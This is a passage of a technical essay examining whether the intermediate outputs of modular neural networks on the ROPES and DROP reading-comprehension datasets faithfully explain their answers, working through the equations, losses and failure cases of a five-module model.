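# Do intermediate module outputs explain the answers of neural reading-comprehension models, and how far can small labelled sets supervise them?

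## The reading task and the idea of a network built from named steps

Machine reading comprehension is the task of having a computer answer questions about a passage of text. By 2019 the usual method was to train one large neural network that takes in the passage and the question and produces an answer, with no intermediate output that a person could inspect. A smaller body of work instead uses networks built from modules. A module is a part of the network to which the designers assign one named step, such as finding the cause described in a passage, and its output is whatever it passes on to the next part. Designers have offered these outputs as an explanation of the answer. They explain it only if each module actually performs its assigned step and the answer actually comes from what the modules pass on.

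### A dataset about causes and effects

*Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (Lin, Tafjord and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROPES, a dataset in which the reader applies a rule from one text to a case in another, a kind of reading that earlier datasets had mostly left out. Each question comes with a background passage, which states a general relation, and a second passage, the situation, which describes a particular case.

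*Towards Interpretable Reasoning over Paragraph Effects in Situation* (Ren, Geng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with an example about salt. According to the background passage, some people used to suffer from developmental difficulties, iodide in the diet usually treats these conditions, and table salt is an easy way to supply it. The situation is that people in Salt village used regular salt and people in Sand village used iodized salt. The question is which village had more people with developmental difficulties, and the answer is Salt. A second question replaces "more" with "less", and its answer is Sand.

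In this example, the villages are the two "worlds" that the question compares, iodized salt is the "cause property", and developmental difficulties are the "effect property". The background passage relates the two properties negatively, meaning that more iodized salt goes with fewer developmental difficulties. Answering the question requires both passages, because the background does not mention the villages and the situation does not mention illness.

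Lin and colleagues collected background passages by scraping science textbooks and Wikipedia for text containing phrases such as "leads to" or "increases", then removed by hand the passages that stated no relation. Nearly all the remaining passages were about physical science (49%) or life science (45%), with a little economics. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose from five passages at a time and wrote situations, questions and answers, with ten questions per task. The instructions encouraged them to write minimal pairs like the two salt questions, where a tiny change of wording flips the answer, so that a model could not do well from the wording alone. Every answer is a span, a stretch of words copied from the situation or the question, usually only a word or two long. The dataset has 14,322 questions, with 10,924 for training, 1,688 for development and 1,710 for testing.

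The questions are rather uniform in their logic. In a random sample of 100, the team classed 71% as effect comparisons, in which, as in the salt question, the situation gives the cause in two worlds and the reader compares the effects. Another 15% were cause comparisons, in which the situation gives the effects and the reader compares the causes. For example, the Indian Ocean has turned acidic while the Arctic has not, and the reader must work out which holds less carbon dioxide. Predictions about a single world made up 6%, and 8% fitted no type. About six questions in seven therefore compare two worlds, which makes it plausible to answer most of ROPES with one fixed sequence of steps.

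The wording varies more. In two thirds of the sample, the situation explicitly mentioned the cause or effect. In the rest, the reader had to infer it, either from common sense or by recognising, say, that a man who does "very intensive workouts" is an example of "continued exercise".

The team first divided the data by situation. Models scored high on this split because a few prolific workers had written many of the questions, and their habits appeared on both sides of it. The team therefore divided the data by annotator instead, which affects every later score. Seven people wrote the training questions, two others wrote the development set, and another two wrote the test set. Models then had trouble generalising to the new writers, and the development and test sets were rather different from each other.

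### What a black-box model does with the text

The baseline in the 2019 paper builds on the encoder RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019). An encoder takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns one vector for each token. In the larger version of RoBERTa, each vector has 1,024 numbers. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the training procedure hides some of the tokens in unlabelled text, over 160 gigabytes of it for RoBERTa, and adjusts the network until it predicts them well. In fine-tuning, training continues on labelled examples of the task.

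The vectors are contextual, meaning that the encoder computes each one from the whole input. The word "salt" therefore has a different vector in "regular salt" than in "iodized salt". This helps accuracy a great deal, but the vector at one word may also carry information about words elsewhere, which makes it harder to treat that word's position as an explanation.

To turn vectors into choices, these models use a function called softmax. It takes a list of scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, which may be any numbers at all, and returns positive numbers that sum to one:

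$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network gives the tokens "iodized", "salt" and "diets" the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same and the largest score gets most of the total, but no token gets exactly zero.

An attention vector is a list of such weights over the words of a text. A person can read it as highlighting, which here falls mainly on "iodized". The network multiplies each token's vector $h_i$ by the token's weight $p_i$ and adds up the results, so the next part of the network receives the single vector $\sum_i p_i h_i$. This sum also depends on the token vectors, so inspecting the weights alone does not reveal everything in it.

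The black-box baseline adds little to the encoder. It joins the background, the situation and the question into one input, scores each token separately as the start and the end of the answer, applies softmax to each set of scores, and returns the best span. It has no component dedicated to finding a cause or comparing two villages.

### Exact match, F1 and the scores of 2019

ROPES uses two measures that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) defined in *SQuAD*, the paper behind an earlier and much larger reading dataset. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions that are identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared tokens. If precision $P$ is the share of predicted tokens that appear in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of reference tokens that appear in the prediction, then

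$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and the dataset's score is the average over questions. For the reference "Salt", the prediction "Salt village" has a precision of one half and a recall of one, so its F1 is 0.67 while its exact match is zero. That seems fair. It seems less fair that "Sand village" earns 0.5 where the reference is "Salt village", a weakness that matters on a dataset full of such pairs.

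| System, 2019 | Development EM | Development F1 | Test EM | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large | 59.7 | 70.2 | 55.4 | 61.1 |
| RoBERTa large, background passage removed | 48.7 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| RoBERTa large, first fine-tuned on school exam questions | 60.1 | 73.5 | 55.5 | 61.6 |
| Human experts (400 questions) | – | – | 82.7 | 89.0 |

The best model in the table, from Lin and colleagues, reached 61.6% F1 on the test set, compared with 89.0% for people. Even that score overstates its ability, because most questions have only two sensible answers, and a system that found both and picked one at random would be right about half the time. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs*, confirmed that the baseline had roughly this problem. It reliably found the two or three reasonable candidates but had difficulty choosing between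 them.

The second row of the table bears most directly on explanation. Without the background passage, the model lacks the rule it is supposed to apply, yet its test F1 fell by less than a point. On the development set it fell by 15 points, so the passage did help there. Some of the correct answers may have come from general knowledge picked up in pretraining, and some from quirks in how people write questions, so a correct answer on ROPES is weak evidence that a model worked from cause to effect. The best published results listed in *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) in May 2020 are a further sign of this. They were 61.1 on ROPES and 32.5 on a companion set in which experts had altered the questions to depart from the dataset's usual patterns.

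All of these scores come from encoders of 2019 and early 2020, but they explain why people wanted a model whose steps they could check.

### Networks assembled from modules

The idea of such a model came from work on questions about images. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) observed that "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?". They proposed building a new network for each question from reusable modules. A grammatical parser turns a question such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" into a layout of these modules. One module attends to the red shapes in the image and another to the circles. A third shifts the attention from the circles to the region above them, a fourth keeps only the overlap between that region and the red shapes, and the last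 checks whether anything is left.

Nobody labelled the red shapes for the first module. The team trained all the modules together on images, questions and answers, and expected that specialisation "arises naturally from the training objective". Their complete model also included a network that took in only the question, and they combined its prediction with that of the modules. They added this network partly so that the model could guess sensibly when the image was poor. For example, "brown" is a reasonable answer to a question about the colour of a bear. The question-only network did not use the modules, so even the first module networks could reach an answer without relying on their own steps.

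Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019) extended the design to text in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*. They worked on DROP (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 96,567 questions that require operations such as counting, sorting and arithmetic over a paragraph, often the summary of an American football game. For "How many field goals were scored?" the program is count(find[field goals]). The find module puts attention on every field goal in the paragraph, and the count module turns that attention into a number. "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" needs four modules in sequence. The first finds the field goals, the second keeps those from the second quarter, the third picks out the longest, and the fourth moves the attention from that goal to its kicker.

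The find module computes how similar each question token is to each passage token, then applies softmax to give every question token $i$ an attention vector $A_i$ over the passage. It outputs the sum $\sum_i Q_i A_i$, where $Q_i$ is the weight the parser puts on question token $i$. If the parser puts the weight on "field" and "goals", the output should give high attention to the field goals in the passage.

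Comparison works in the same soft manner. One paragraph in the 2019 paper gives the age structure of a city, and the question is whether the group aged 25 to 44 or the group aged 45 to 64 was smaller. Two find modules produce attention vectors $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the two groups. A further step attaches to each a probability distribution over the numbers in the paragraph, which should peak at 15.3% for the first group and 10.3% for the second. From these the module computes the probability $w_1$ that the first group has the smaller number and the probability $w_2$ that the second group has it. It then uses the two probabilities as weights on the attention vectors, so that its output is

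$$w_1 P_1 + w_2 P_2$$

If the distributions are sharp, the output is nearly identical to $P_2$ and the answer is "45 to 64", but if they are blurred, the output is a mixture. The model uses soft distributions to keep every operation differentiable, so the training procedure can work out how a small change in any module would have changed the final answer and adjust all the modules at once.

Gupta and colleagues tested the model on the part of DROP that their modules could in principle handle, about a quarter of the dataset. It scored 77.4% F1 there, against 76.5% for the best black-box model they compared. On counting questions it scored lower, at 55.7% against 61.6%. On the complete development data, with a module for addition and subtraction added, it scored 65.4% against 72.8%. Part of their explanation is that when a question needs reasoning that no available module can express, training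 pushes the existing modules to do it anyway, and they get worse at the steps they are named for.

ROPES allows a simpler design because most of its questions need the same steps, so one arrangement of modules can serve for all of them. Liu and colleagues, in their 2020 ROPES model, used modules called Select, Chain and Predict. These names describe general operations, which gives a reader little basis for judging whether a module's output for a given passage is right. Ren and colleagues chose five modules with more specific names, covering the worlds, the cause and effect properties, the relation between those properties, the comparison of the worlds, and the conclusion. With these modules, a person can say what the correct output would be at each step.

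### Two kinds of supervision

What a module learns depends on which correct outputs its designers provide during training. Under end-task supervision, they provide only the final answers. Under auxiliary supervision, they also provide the outputs of some intermediate steps.

End-task supervision needs no extra labelling, because question datasets already include answers, but it gives little information about what the intermediate steps should produce. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* with the program count(find[field goals]). The find module has to learn which spans in a paragraph are field goals, and the only feedback is the correct count. If a game had three field goals and three touchdowns, a find module that picked out the touchdowns would lead to the correct answer, and training would reward it.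 Giving the model the correct program does not solve this, because the program specifies which modules run and in what order, but not what each should output.

The salt question has the same problem. Suppose one module's output wrongly indicates that Salt village used more iodized salt, and another's wrongly indicates that iodized salt goes with more developmental difficulties. The two mistakes cancel, and the network gives the correct answer, Salt. It would give the same answer if both outputs were right, so we can't tell from the answer alone whether they were.

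Auxiliary supervision can tell these cases apart, but it requires extra labels. In their 2019 work on DROP, Gupta and colleagues used rules to generate the labels. For a question about the longest touchdown, for instance, they found each mention of "touchdown" in the paragraph and took the nearest number to be its length. They supplied programs for 2,000 of their 20,000 training questions and module outputs for 1,000. Supervising the module outputs raised the final F1 only from 76.3% to 77.4%, though this score measures the answers and doesn't show how much the intermediate steps improved. Ren and colleagues labelled by hand and trained their modules on 1,074 ROPES questions, about a tenth of the training set.

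### What modules were supposed to offer

Modules are attractive for their interpretability as well as their accuracy. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) point out that a reader can see both the program and the output of every step on the way to the answer. Gupta and colleagues had argued in 2019 that this lets a developer trace a mistake to the module at fault and give that module extra supervision, which a black-box model does not permit. In 2021, Gupta and colleagues added that visible steps give some confidence that a model is not just exploiting accidents of the dataset. This is a serious advantage for ROPES, given the experiment with the missing background passage.

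Suppose a model answers the first salt question with "Sand". If the model is a black box, the developer has little more than the wrong span to go on, but with modules the developer can check each intermediate output. The developer might find that the worlds, the cause and the effect are right, and that Sand village correctly comes out as the one with more iodized salt, but that the relation module has put most of its probability on "positive". The error is then in the relation module, and the remedy is more labelled examples of negative relations. This diagnosis depends on each module performing the operation it is named after, however, and Subramanian and colleagues point out that training on final answers does not guarantee this.

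## How the five-module model gets from a passage to an answer

Ren and colleagues' model answers a question in two stages. In the first, an encoder processes the texts and five modules determine which of two worlds has more of the effect property. In the second, a fixed template turns that result into an English sentence, and a separate network uses the sentence to select the answer, so the five modules don't select it themselves. For the salt question, the modules should produce the following.

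| Module | What it works from | What it outputs | Correct output for the salt question |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Detection | Vectors of the situation | Two attention vectors over the situation | "Salt village" and "Sand village" |
| Effect and Cause Detection | Vectors of the background and the average vector of the situation | Two attention vectors over the background | "developmental difficulties" and "iodized salt" |
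| Relation Classification | Background vectors, weighted by the effect and cause attention | Probabilities of a negative and a positive relation | Negative |
| Comparison | Vectors of both passages, weighted by the world and cause attention | Probability that each world has more of the cause property | Sand village |
| Reasoning | The probabilities from Relation Classification and Comparison | Probability that each world has more of the effect property | Salt village |

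These values are based on the passage printed in the paper, in which Sand village uses iodized salt. The paper's explanation of the later modules mistakenly swaps the two villages.

### The encoder and the missing question

The encoder is RoBERTa large, as in the black-box baseline. Ren and colleagues sort its token vectors, each with $d = 1{,}024$ numbers, into three matrices with one row per token. $H^q$ holds the question, $H^s$ the situation ($n$ rows), and $H^b$ the background ($m$ rows). Any module can use these matrices directly, regardless of the outputs of earlier modules.

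The modules are small compared with the encoder. The first-stage network has 361.7 million parameters, while the second-stage network, which is little more than RoBERTa large, has 355.4 million. The modules thus account for about 6.3 million parameters, less than 2% of the first stage. Much of the processing needed to understand the passage may therefore happen in the encoder, before the first module runs.

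The question matrix $H^q$ does not appear in any module's formula. The question can influence the modules only through the encoder, which processes the question, situation and background together, so the situation and background vectors already reflect the question. This can work well, as in two of the paper's examples that share a background about acid rain and a situation comparing Seattle with St. Louis. For a question about wildlife, the model selects "wildlife" as the effect and "acid rain" as the cause, and for one about sulfur oxides, it selects "sulfur oxides" and "coal-fired power plants".

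World Detection can also pick the wrong worlds. In another example, Tony will fish on Friday at Bear Lake, near a factory that dumps waste, and on Saturday at Fox Lake, in a secluded valley. One question asks which lake has more fish, and another asks on which day Tony will visit the lake with more fish. The model detected the two lakes as the worlds for both questions and answered "Fox Lake" to both, although the second answer should be "Saturday". Ren and colleagues attribute such errors to the situation being much longer than the question. Based on the formulas, World Detection's lack of direct access to the question may also contribute.

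### Finding the worlds

World Detection passes each situation vector through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, here with three layers, that returns one score per token. Softmax turns the scores into an attention vector. The module does this twice, once for each world:

$$p^s_{w_1} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{MLP}(H^s; \theta_{w_1})), \qquad p^s_{w_2} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{MLP}(H^s; \theta_{w_2}))$$

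The superscript shows which text the attention covers (here $s$, the situation), and the subscript shows what it should pick out. The two MLPs, with parameters $\theta_{w_1}$ and $\theta_{w_2}$, have the same form, so only training makes one pick out Salt village and the other Sand village.

To show an attention vector to a person, Ren and colleagues convert it into a span. They start with the token that has the highest weight and extend the span left and right for as long as each neighbouring token has a weight above $1/l$, where $l$ is the length of the paragraph. Every token would have that weight if the attention were spread evenly. In a situation of 40 tokens, the threshold is 0.025, so if "Sand" has a weight of 0.7, "village" has 0.2, and the words on either side have almost none, the span is "Sand village". The later modules receive the whole attention vector, including the small weights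 that the span leaves out.

The model assumes two worlds because most ROPES questions compare two. Ren and colleagues write that adding MLPs would let it handle more. The extra MLPs would be enough to find the additional worlds, but the formula for the Reasoning module mixes exactly two, so a third would also require a new rule there.

### From the effect to the cause

The next module finds the effect property in the background with an MLP of its own:

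$$p^b_e = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{MLP}(H^b; \theta_e))$$

It finds the cause differently, by shifting attention from the effect to the cause. The operation is the "relocate" step with which Gupta and colleagues moved attention from a field goal to its kicker. For every pair of background tokens $i$ and $j$, it computes a score

$$R_{ij} = w^{T}\,[(s + H^b_i);\; H^b_j;\; (s + H^b_i) \odot H^b_j]$$

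Here $s$ is the average of all the situation vectors. Gupta and colleagues had a vector for the question in its place. The semicolons join vectors end to end, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number, and $w$ is a learned list of $3d$ weights. Softmax then turns each row of $R$ into a distribution over the background. Row $i$ should show where the cause is if the effect is at token $i$. The attention for the cause is the average of the rows, weighted by the attention for the effect:

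$$p^b_c = R^{T} p^b_e = \sum_i p^b_{e,i}\, R_i$$

If the effect attention puts 0.6 on "developmental" and 0.4 on "difficulties", the module adds 0.6 times the row for "developmental" to 0.4 times the row for "difficulties". Ideally, both rows peak at "iodized salt".

The name of the step implies that the search for the cause starts from the effect. The formula permits this but does not require it. If we split $w$ into three parts $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the score becomes

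$$w_1 \cdot (s + H^b_i) \;+\; w_2 \cdot H^b_j \;+\; w_3 \cdot (s \odot H^b_j) \;+\; w_3 \cdot (H^b_i \odot H^b_j)$$

The term with $w_1$ has no effect, because it is the same for every $j$ in a row and adding a constant to all the scores in a row does not change their softmax. The next two terms do not involve $i$, so they contribute the same amounts to every row. Only the last term connects a candidate cause to a particular effect. If training leaves that term small, all the rows are nearly the same and the module selects the same cause whatever the effect is. It could still be right most of the time, since a short background passage often describes one main cause, but it would be selecting words that look like causes, and the displayed spans would not reveal this.

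### Classifying the relation

Relation Classification uses the two attention vectors to form two weighted sums of background vectors, one for the effect and one for the cause. It joins them and passes the result through another MLP:

$$p_{rel} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}([\,H^{b\,T} p^b_e;\; H^{b\,T} p^b_c\,]; \theta_{rel})\big) = [\,p_{rel-},\; p_{rel+}\,]$$

The output is two probabilities, one that the relation is negative ($p_{rel-}$) and one that it is positive. For iodized salt and developmental difficulties, $p_{rel-}$ should be larger.

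In the salt passage, this relation comes from the statement that the conditions "could usually be treated" by adding iodide to the diet, but neither displayed span includes that statement. The module can still be right because the vectors are contextual, and the one for "difficulties" may already encode that iodide relieves them. A person who sees only "iodized salt" and "developmental difficulties" has to trust that the vectors contain the missing information.

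### Comparing the worlds

The Comparison module needs to find what the situation says about the cause in each world and then decide which world has more of it. It begins by carrying the cause attention over from the background to the situation:

$$M_{ij} = H^s_i\, W_{sb}\, H^{b\,T}_j, \qquad p^s_c = M\, p^b_c$$

$W_{sb}$ is a learned matrix, and $M_{ij}$ measures how well situation token $i$ matches background token $j$. In the salt example, "iodized" in the situation should score high because the cause in the background is iodized salt. Ren and colleagues do not normalise $M$, so the entries can be of any size and can be negative. This means $p^s_c$ is not an attention vector, despite its symbol.

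Next, the module multiplies these scores by the attention for each world, token by token, and applies softmax:

$$p^s_{c_{w_1}} = \mathrm{softmax}(p^s_{w_1} \odot p^s_c), \qquad p^s_{c_{w_2}} = \mathrm{softmax}(p^s_{w_2} \odot p^s_c)$$

This is meant to mask out whatever belongs to the other world. The attention for Salt village should end up on "regular salt" and the attention for Sand village on "iodized salt", which are the two worlds' cause values.

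Finally, the module scores each cause value against the cause property. If $u = H^{b\,T} p^b_c$ is the weighted sum for the cause in the background, and $v_i = H^{s\,T} p^s_{c_{w_i}}$ is the weighted sum for world $i$ in the situation, then

$$\mathrm{logit}_{w_i} = u^{T}\, W_{com}\, v_i, \qquad p_{com} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{logit}_{w_1}, \mathrm{logit}_{w_2})$$

where $W_{com}$ is another learned matrix. A softmax over two scores depends only on the difference between them. To give Salt village 0.1 and Sand village 0.9, the score for Sand village must be higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

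These two probabilities are easier to interpret than the output of some earlier designs. *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) also included a Compare module, for questions such as whether two people have the same nationality, but it merged two weighted sums into a single vector with no obvious meaning to a person. Two probabilities also leave far less room than a vector for information beyond the comparison.

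Ren and colleagues describe each probability as the probability that a world is "relevant" to the cause property, and the model treats the more relevant world as the one with more of the cause. Relevance and amount agree in the salt example, since "iodized salt" is both a closer match to the cause and more of it. They can differ when the descriptions of the two worlds share most of their words. In one of the paper's failed examples, Steve does not smoke and Bill does, and the question is who is more likely to get lung cancer. The model correctly found "not smoking" as the cause, "does not smoke" for Steve, "smokes" for Bill and a negative relation. It then scored Bill as having more of "not smoking", and so wrongly answered Steve.

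The comparison module of Gupta and colleagues works on numbers, and the meaning of "smaller" is built into its formula. The ROPES model has to learn the meaning of "more" through $W_{com}$, a matrix of about a million learned weights, and the encoder beneath it. This approach is more flexible, which is necessary because many ROPES situations contain no numbers. The model did rank 7,351 motorcyclists above 4,351 in one example, but nothing in its formula would make it do so reliably.

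### A mask that does not quite mask

Ren and colleagues say the masking step "ensures the alignment between each world and its cause property", but the printed formula only makes that alignment possible.

One difficulty is that world names and cause values are different words. If World Detection works well, the attention for Sand village is high on "Sand" and close to zero on "iodized". Multiplying by that attention almost removes "iodized", the word the module is supposed to keep.

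Multiplying by zero does not remove a word either. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each entry, and $e^0 = 1$, so a fully masked word still gets a share of the total. The shares can be surprisingly even. Ren and colleagues fixed the length of the situation at 200 positions. If the cause scores were ordinary attention weights between 0 and 1, no product could exceed 1, and the most that any word could receive would be

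$$\frac{e}{e + 199} \approx 1.3\%$$

while a fully masked word would receive about 0.5%. If only 60 positions took part, because the network ignored the empty ones, the figures would be 4.4% and 1.6%. Either way, the output would hardly single anything out.

The mask can still work because the cause scores, unlike ordinary attention weights, have no upper limit. Suppose "iodized" has a cause score of 600 and gets an attention weight of 0.01 for Sand village and 0.001 for Salt village, and that the products for all other words are close to zero. The products for "iodized" are then 6 and 0.6. After softmax over 200 positions, the word receives 67% of the total for Sand village and 0.9% for Salt village, which is the right pairing. But the pairing depends entirely on the difference between 0.01 and 0.001, and neither weight affects the displayed spans "Sand village" and "Salt village".

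A high weight on a world's name can also easily upset such a pairing. The name "Sand" might have a weight of 0.9 in its world's attention. With a cause score of only 10, its product would be 9, giving it 93% of the total and leaving "iodized" with less than 5%. The network therefore must learn to give world names cause scores near or below zero.

Training encourages the network to learn all this, because the labels include the cause value for each world. But the labels for the worlds hinder this, because they reward the network for moving weight onto "Sand" and away from every other word, including "iodized", whose small weight the mask depends on.

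There are well-known ways to mask more strictly. In their filter module, Gupta and colleagues multiply an attention vector by a mask and divide by the total, without a second softmax, so zeros stay zero. According to the documentation of AllenNLP, a software library for language research, ordinary softmax "does not work" when some entries should be masked. One of the library's remedies is to replace those entries with a very large negative number, which softmax turns into almost zero. Neither method alone would be an improvement here, because a strict mask built from the world names would delete "iodized" altogether. The ROPES model may therefore work partly because its mask leaves some weight on the words it is meant to exclude.

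This analysis is an inference from the equations as printed. Ren and colleagues also released code, which may compute the mask differently. One of their failed examples fits the analysis. Greg sees Carl doing some warm-ups before a marathon and laughs at him, and the question is who is more likely to get injured. The model displayed "warm ups" as the cause value for both men, although the phrase occurs only once in the situation and describes Carl. It nevertheless scored Greg as having warmed up more, and so answered "Carl" when the correct answer was "Greg". The two scores in the Comparison module share the same $u$, the same $W_{com}$ and the same token vectors, so only the two worlds' attention weights can make them differ. Since the displayed spans were identical, the difference in Greg's favour came from weights that the display left out.

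### A Reasoning module with nothing to learn

The Reasoning module combines two verdicts. World 1 has more of the effect if it has more of the cause and the relation is positive, or if world 2 has more of the cause and the relation is negative. The module adds up the probabilities of these two cases, and does the same for world 2:

$$p_{e_{w_1}} = p_{com_{w_1}}\, p_{rel+} + p_{com_{w_2}}\, p_{rel-}$$

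$$p_{e_{w_2}} = p_{com_{w_1}}\, p_{rel-} + p_{com_{w_2}}\, p_{rel+}$$

Let Salt village be world 1 and Sand village world 2. Suppose Comparison gives Salt 0.1 and Sand 0.9, and Relation Classification gives a negative relation 0.8 and a positive one 0.2. Then

$$p_{e_{Salt}} = 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74$$

$$p_{e_{Sand}} = 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

The model concludes that Salt village has more developmental difficulties, which is correct.

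Subtracting the second formula from the first gives a simpler view of the module:

$$p_{e_{w_1}} - p_{e_{w_2}} = (p_{com_{w_1}} - p_{com_{w_2}})(p_{rel+} - p_{rel-})$$

In the example, the formula gives $(-0.8) \times (-0.6) = 0.48$, the difference between 0.74 and 0.26. The formula has no learned parameters. The sign of the result depends only on the signs of the two factors, so anyone who knows which world has more of the cause and whether the relation is negative can work out the Reasoning verdict without running the model. In the paper's printed examples, the Reasoning verdict always matches what the other two verdicts imply, even where the final answer is wrong.

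This is the one step whose name exactly matches its computation, which is a merit because no training can turn the module into something else. But its output gives a reader no evidence beyond what Comparison and Relation Classification have already provided. When two mistakes cancel, as in the earlier version of the salt example, the answer can be exactly as confident as when both modules are right. With Salt at 0.9 in the comparison and a positive relation at 0.8, Salt again comes out at 0.74.

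Uncertainty in either factor also makes the answer uncertain, because both factors lie between −1 and 1 and their product can never be larger in magnitude than the smaller factor. If Relation Classification is undecided at 0.5 each way, Reasoning gives both villages 0.5, however clear the comparison was.

### Writing a sentence for a second network

The second stage begins by discarding the probabilities. The attention vectors become spans by the rule described above, and for the two-way outputs the system keeps only the more probable class. A Reasoning probability of 0.74 and one of 0.51 thus lead to the same result. The system then fills in a template:

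[World 1] has [larger/smaller] [effect property] than [World 2].

For the salt question, this gives "Salt village has larger developmental difficulties than Sand village". The template doesn't always fit this well. One example question in the paper is whether the load on a computer's processor rose at 8 AM, when Tory stored 301 gigabytes of data, or at 1 PM, when he went to sleep. The modules output "8 AM" and "1 PM" as the worlds, "CPU load goes up" as the effect, and 8 AM as the world with more of it. The template turns these into "8 AM has larger CPU load goes up than 1 PM". The grammar is poor, but a network can probably still use the sentence.

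The template produces a comparison even when the question doesn't ask for one. Another example asks how much faster, in metres per second, sound travels through a duct full of water than through one full of air. The modules picked "5,120 m/s" as the effect, so the sentence would be that channel A has larger 5,120 m/s than channel B. Ren and colleagues list such calculations among the questions their design cannot handle.

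The sentence contains the two worlds, the effect property and the Reasoning verdict. It leaves out the cause, each world's cause value, the relation and the comparison. These can affect the answer only by changing "larger" to "smaller" or the reverse. If the modules find the wrong cause but Reasoning still picks the same world, the sentence does not change.

A separate copy of RoBERTa large then takes the question, the situation and the new sentence as input and selects an answer span in the same way as the black-box baseline. Because its input includes the original question and situation, it can answer without using the new sentence.

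The paper is slightly inconsistent about what else this network reads. Its description of the input leaves out the background passage, which would mean that the rule in the background could reach the answer network only through the sentence. But the formula for the training loss gives the input length as $m + n + k$, where $k$ is the length of the sentence. In the paper's notation, that would include the background and leave out the question. This is probably a slip in the notation, since the network would need the question to answer it.

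This last network must also perform a step that no named module performs and that has no visible output apart from the answer. The modules should produce the same sentence for both salt questions, since Salt village has more developmental difficulties whichever way the question is put. The answer network must then choose Salt or Sand depending on whether the question asks for "more" or "less". Some questions call for a word that is not a world, such as "less" for the question whether Seattle will have more or less sulfur oxides in the air than St. Louis.

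Ren and colleagues also tried replacing the answer network with a few rules. If the question begins with a word such as "which", "who" or "where", the rules return one of the two worlds based on the Reasoning verdict. If it offers a choice such as "more or less", they identify the world the question is mainly about and return the word that fits. For any other question, they return the world with the higher effect probability. The answer depends much more directly on the module outputs in this version, but it scored lower than the network version.

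### Two losses that do not meet

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The first stage has the loss

$$l_{intp} = -\sum_{x \in X} \alpha_x\, \tilde{x}^{T} \log(x)$$

The set $X$ contains nine outputs: the attention vectors for the two worlds, the effect, the cause and the two cause values, and the pairs of probabilities from Relation Classification, Comparison and Reasoning. For each output $x$, the label $\tilde{x}$ is a list with a 1 at every correct position and a 0 elsewhere. If the correct tokens are "iodized" and "salt" and the attention gives them 0.4 each, the contribution is $-(\ln 0.4 + \ln 0.4) \approx 1.83$, multiplied by the weight $\alpha_x$. The lowest possible value before weighting is about 1.39, when each token has 0.5.

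Ren and colleagues chose the weights $\alpha_x$ by trying different values and checking the modules' average performance. They settled on 0.05 for the span outputs, 0.2 each for Comparison and Relation Classification, and 0.3 for Reasoning. The nine weights add up to one if the 0.05 applies to each of the six spans. Reasoning has the largest weight although it has no trainable parameters.

The Reasoning label trains the modules before it. All the operations in the first stage are differentiable, so when Reasoning is wrong, training can adjust Comparison, Relation Classification, the attention vectors they use and the encoder itself. The adjustment isn't always in the right direction. Suppose Relation Classification wrongly gives a positive relation 0.8 in the salt example. The probability that Salt village has more of the effect is then

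$$p_{e_{Salt}} = 0.2 + 0.6\, p_{com_{Salt}}$$

Training on the Reasoning label favours a higher value, which the model can reach if Comparison wrongly outputs that Salt village used more iodized salt. The labels for Comparison and Relation Classification counteract this.

The second stage has an ordinary span loss,

$$l_{ans} = -(\tilde{s}\log s + \tilde{e}\log e)$$

where $s$ and $e$ are now the predicted probabilities for the start and end of the answer, and $\tilde{s}$ and $\tilde{e}$ mark the correct positions.

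Ren and colleagues say they trained their modules "in an end-to-end manner", which in this field often means that errors in the final answer train every part of a system. Here the phrase can apply only to the first stage. Picking the most probable token and writing it into a sentence is not differentiable, so the answer loss cannot propagate back through the sentence to the modules. Ren and colleagues themselves describe two models with two losses, and they note that the modules learned only from the 1,074 labelled questions, not from the final answers to the other training questions.

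In the earlier text models, errors in the final answer also trained the modules. Gupta and colleagues trained their DROP model this way. Jiang and Bansal likewise trained their whole model jointly, using the answers and the entity that links two documents, such as the actress whose later government post the question asks about. A simple rule identified this entity automatically. In both models, training on answers could lead a module to do something other than the step it was named for. The ROPES modules avoid this problem because they are trained only on errors in the labelled steps, but they also gain nothing from the roughly 9,900 training questions that have answers but no step labels.

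In their main experiments, Ren and colleagues trained the modules once, applied them unchanged to the remaining questions, and trained the answer network on their outputs. Its training data therefore included sentences that the modules got wrong, each paired with the correct answer. In those cases, the network could reduce its loss by finding the answer in some other way.

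## What it takes for a module's output to explain an answer

To show that their model is interpretable, Ren and colleagues print examples in which the module outputs make sense and measure how often the outputs agree with human labels. They conclude that each module "performs well on its corresponding sub-task and well explains the reasoning process". The claim about explanation needs different evidence from the claim about performance. The answer network also receives the situation and the question, so every module could perform its step well while the answer came from those inputs alone.

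### Plausible, correct and relied on

People use "interpretable" for at least three properties of a module's output. The output is plausible if it looks right to a human reader. It has step correctness if it agrees with an annotator's label for that step. The answer relies on the output if changing the output changes the answer in the way the new output implies.

An output can have one of these properties without the others. In the salt passage, "thyroid gland function" would be a plausible but incorrect output for the effect property, because the passage says that iodide helps with it but the question is about developmental difficulties. Even a correct output may have no influence on the answer.

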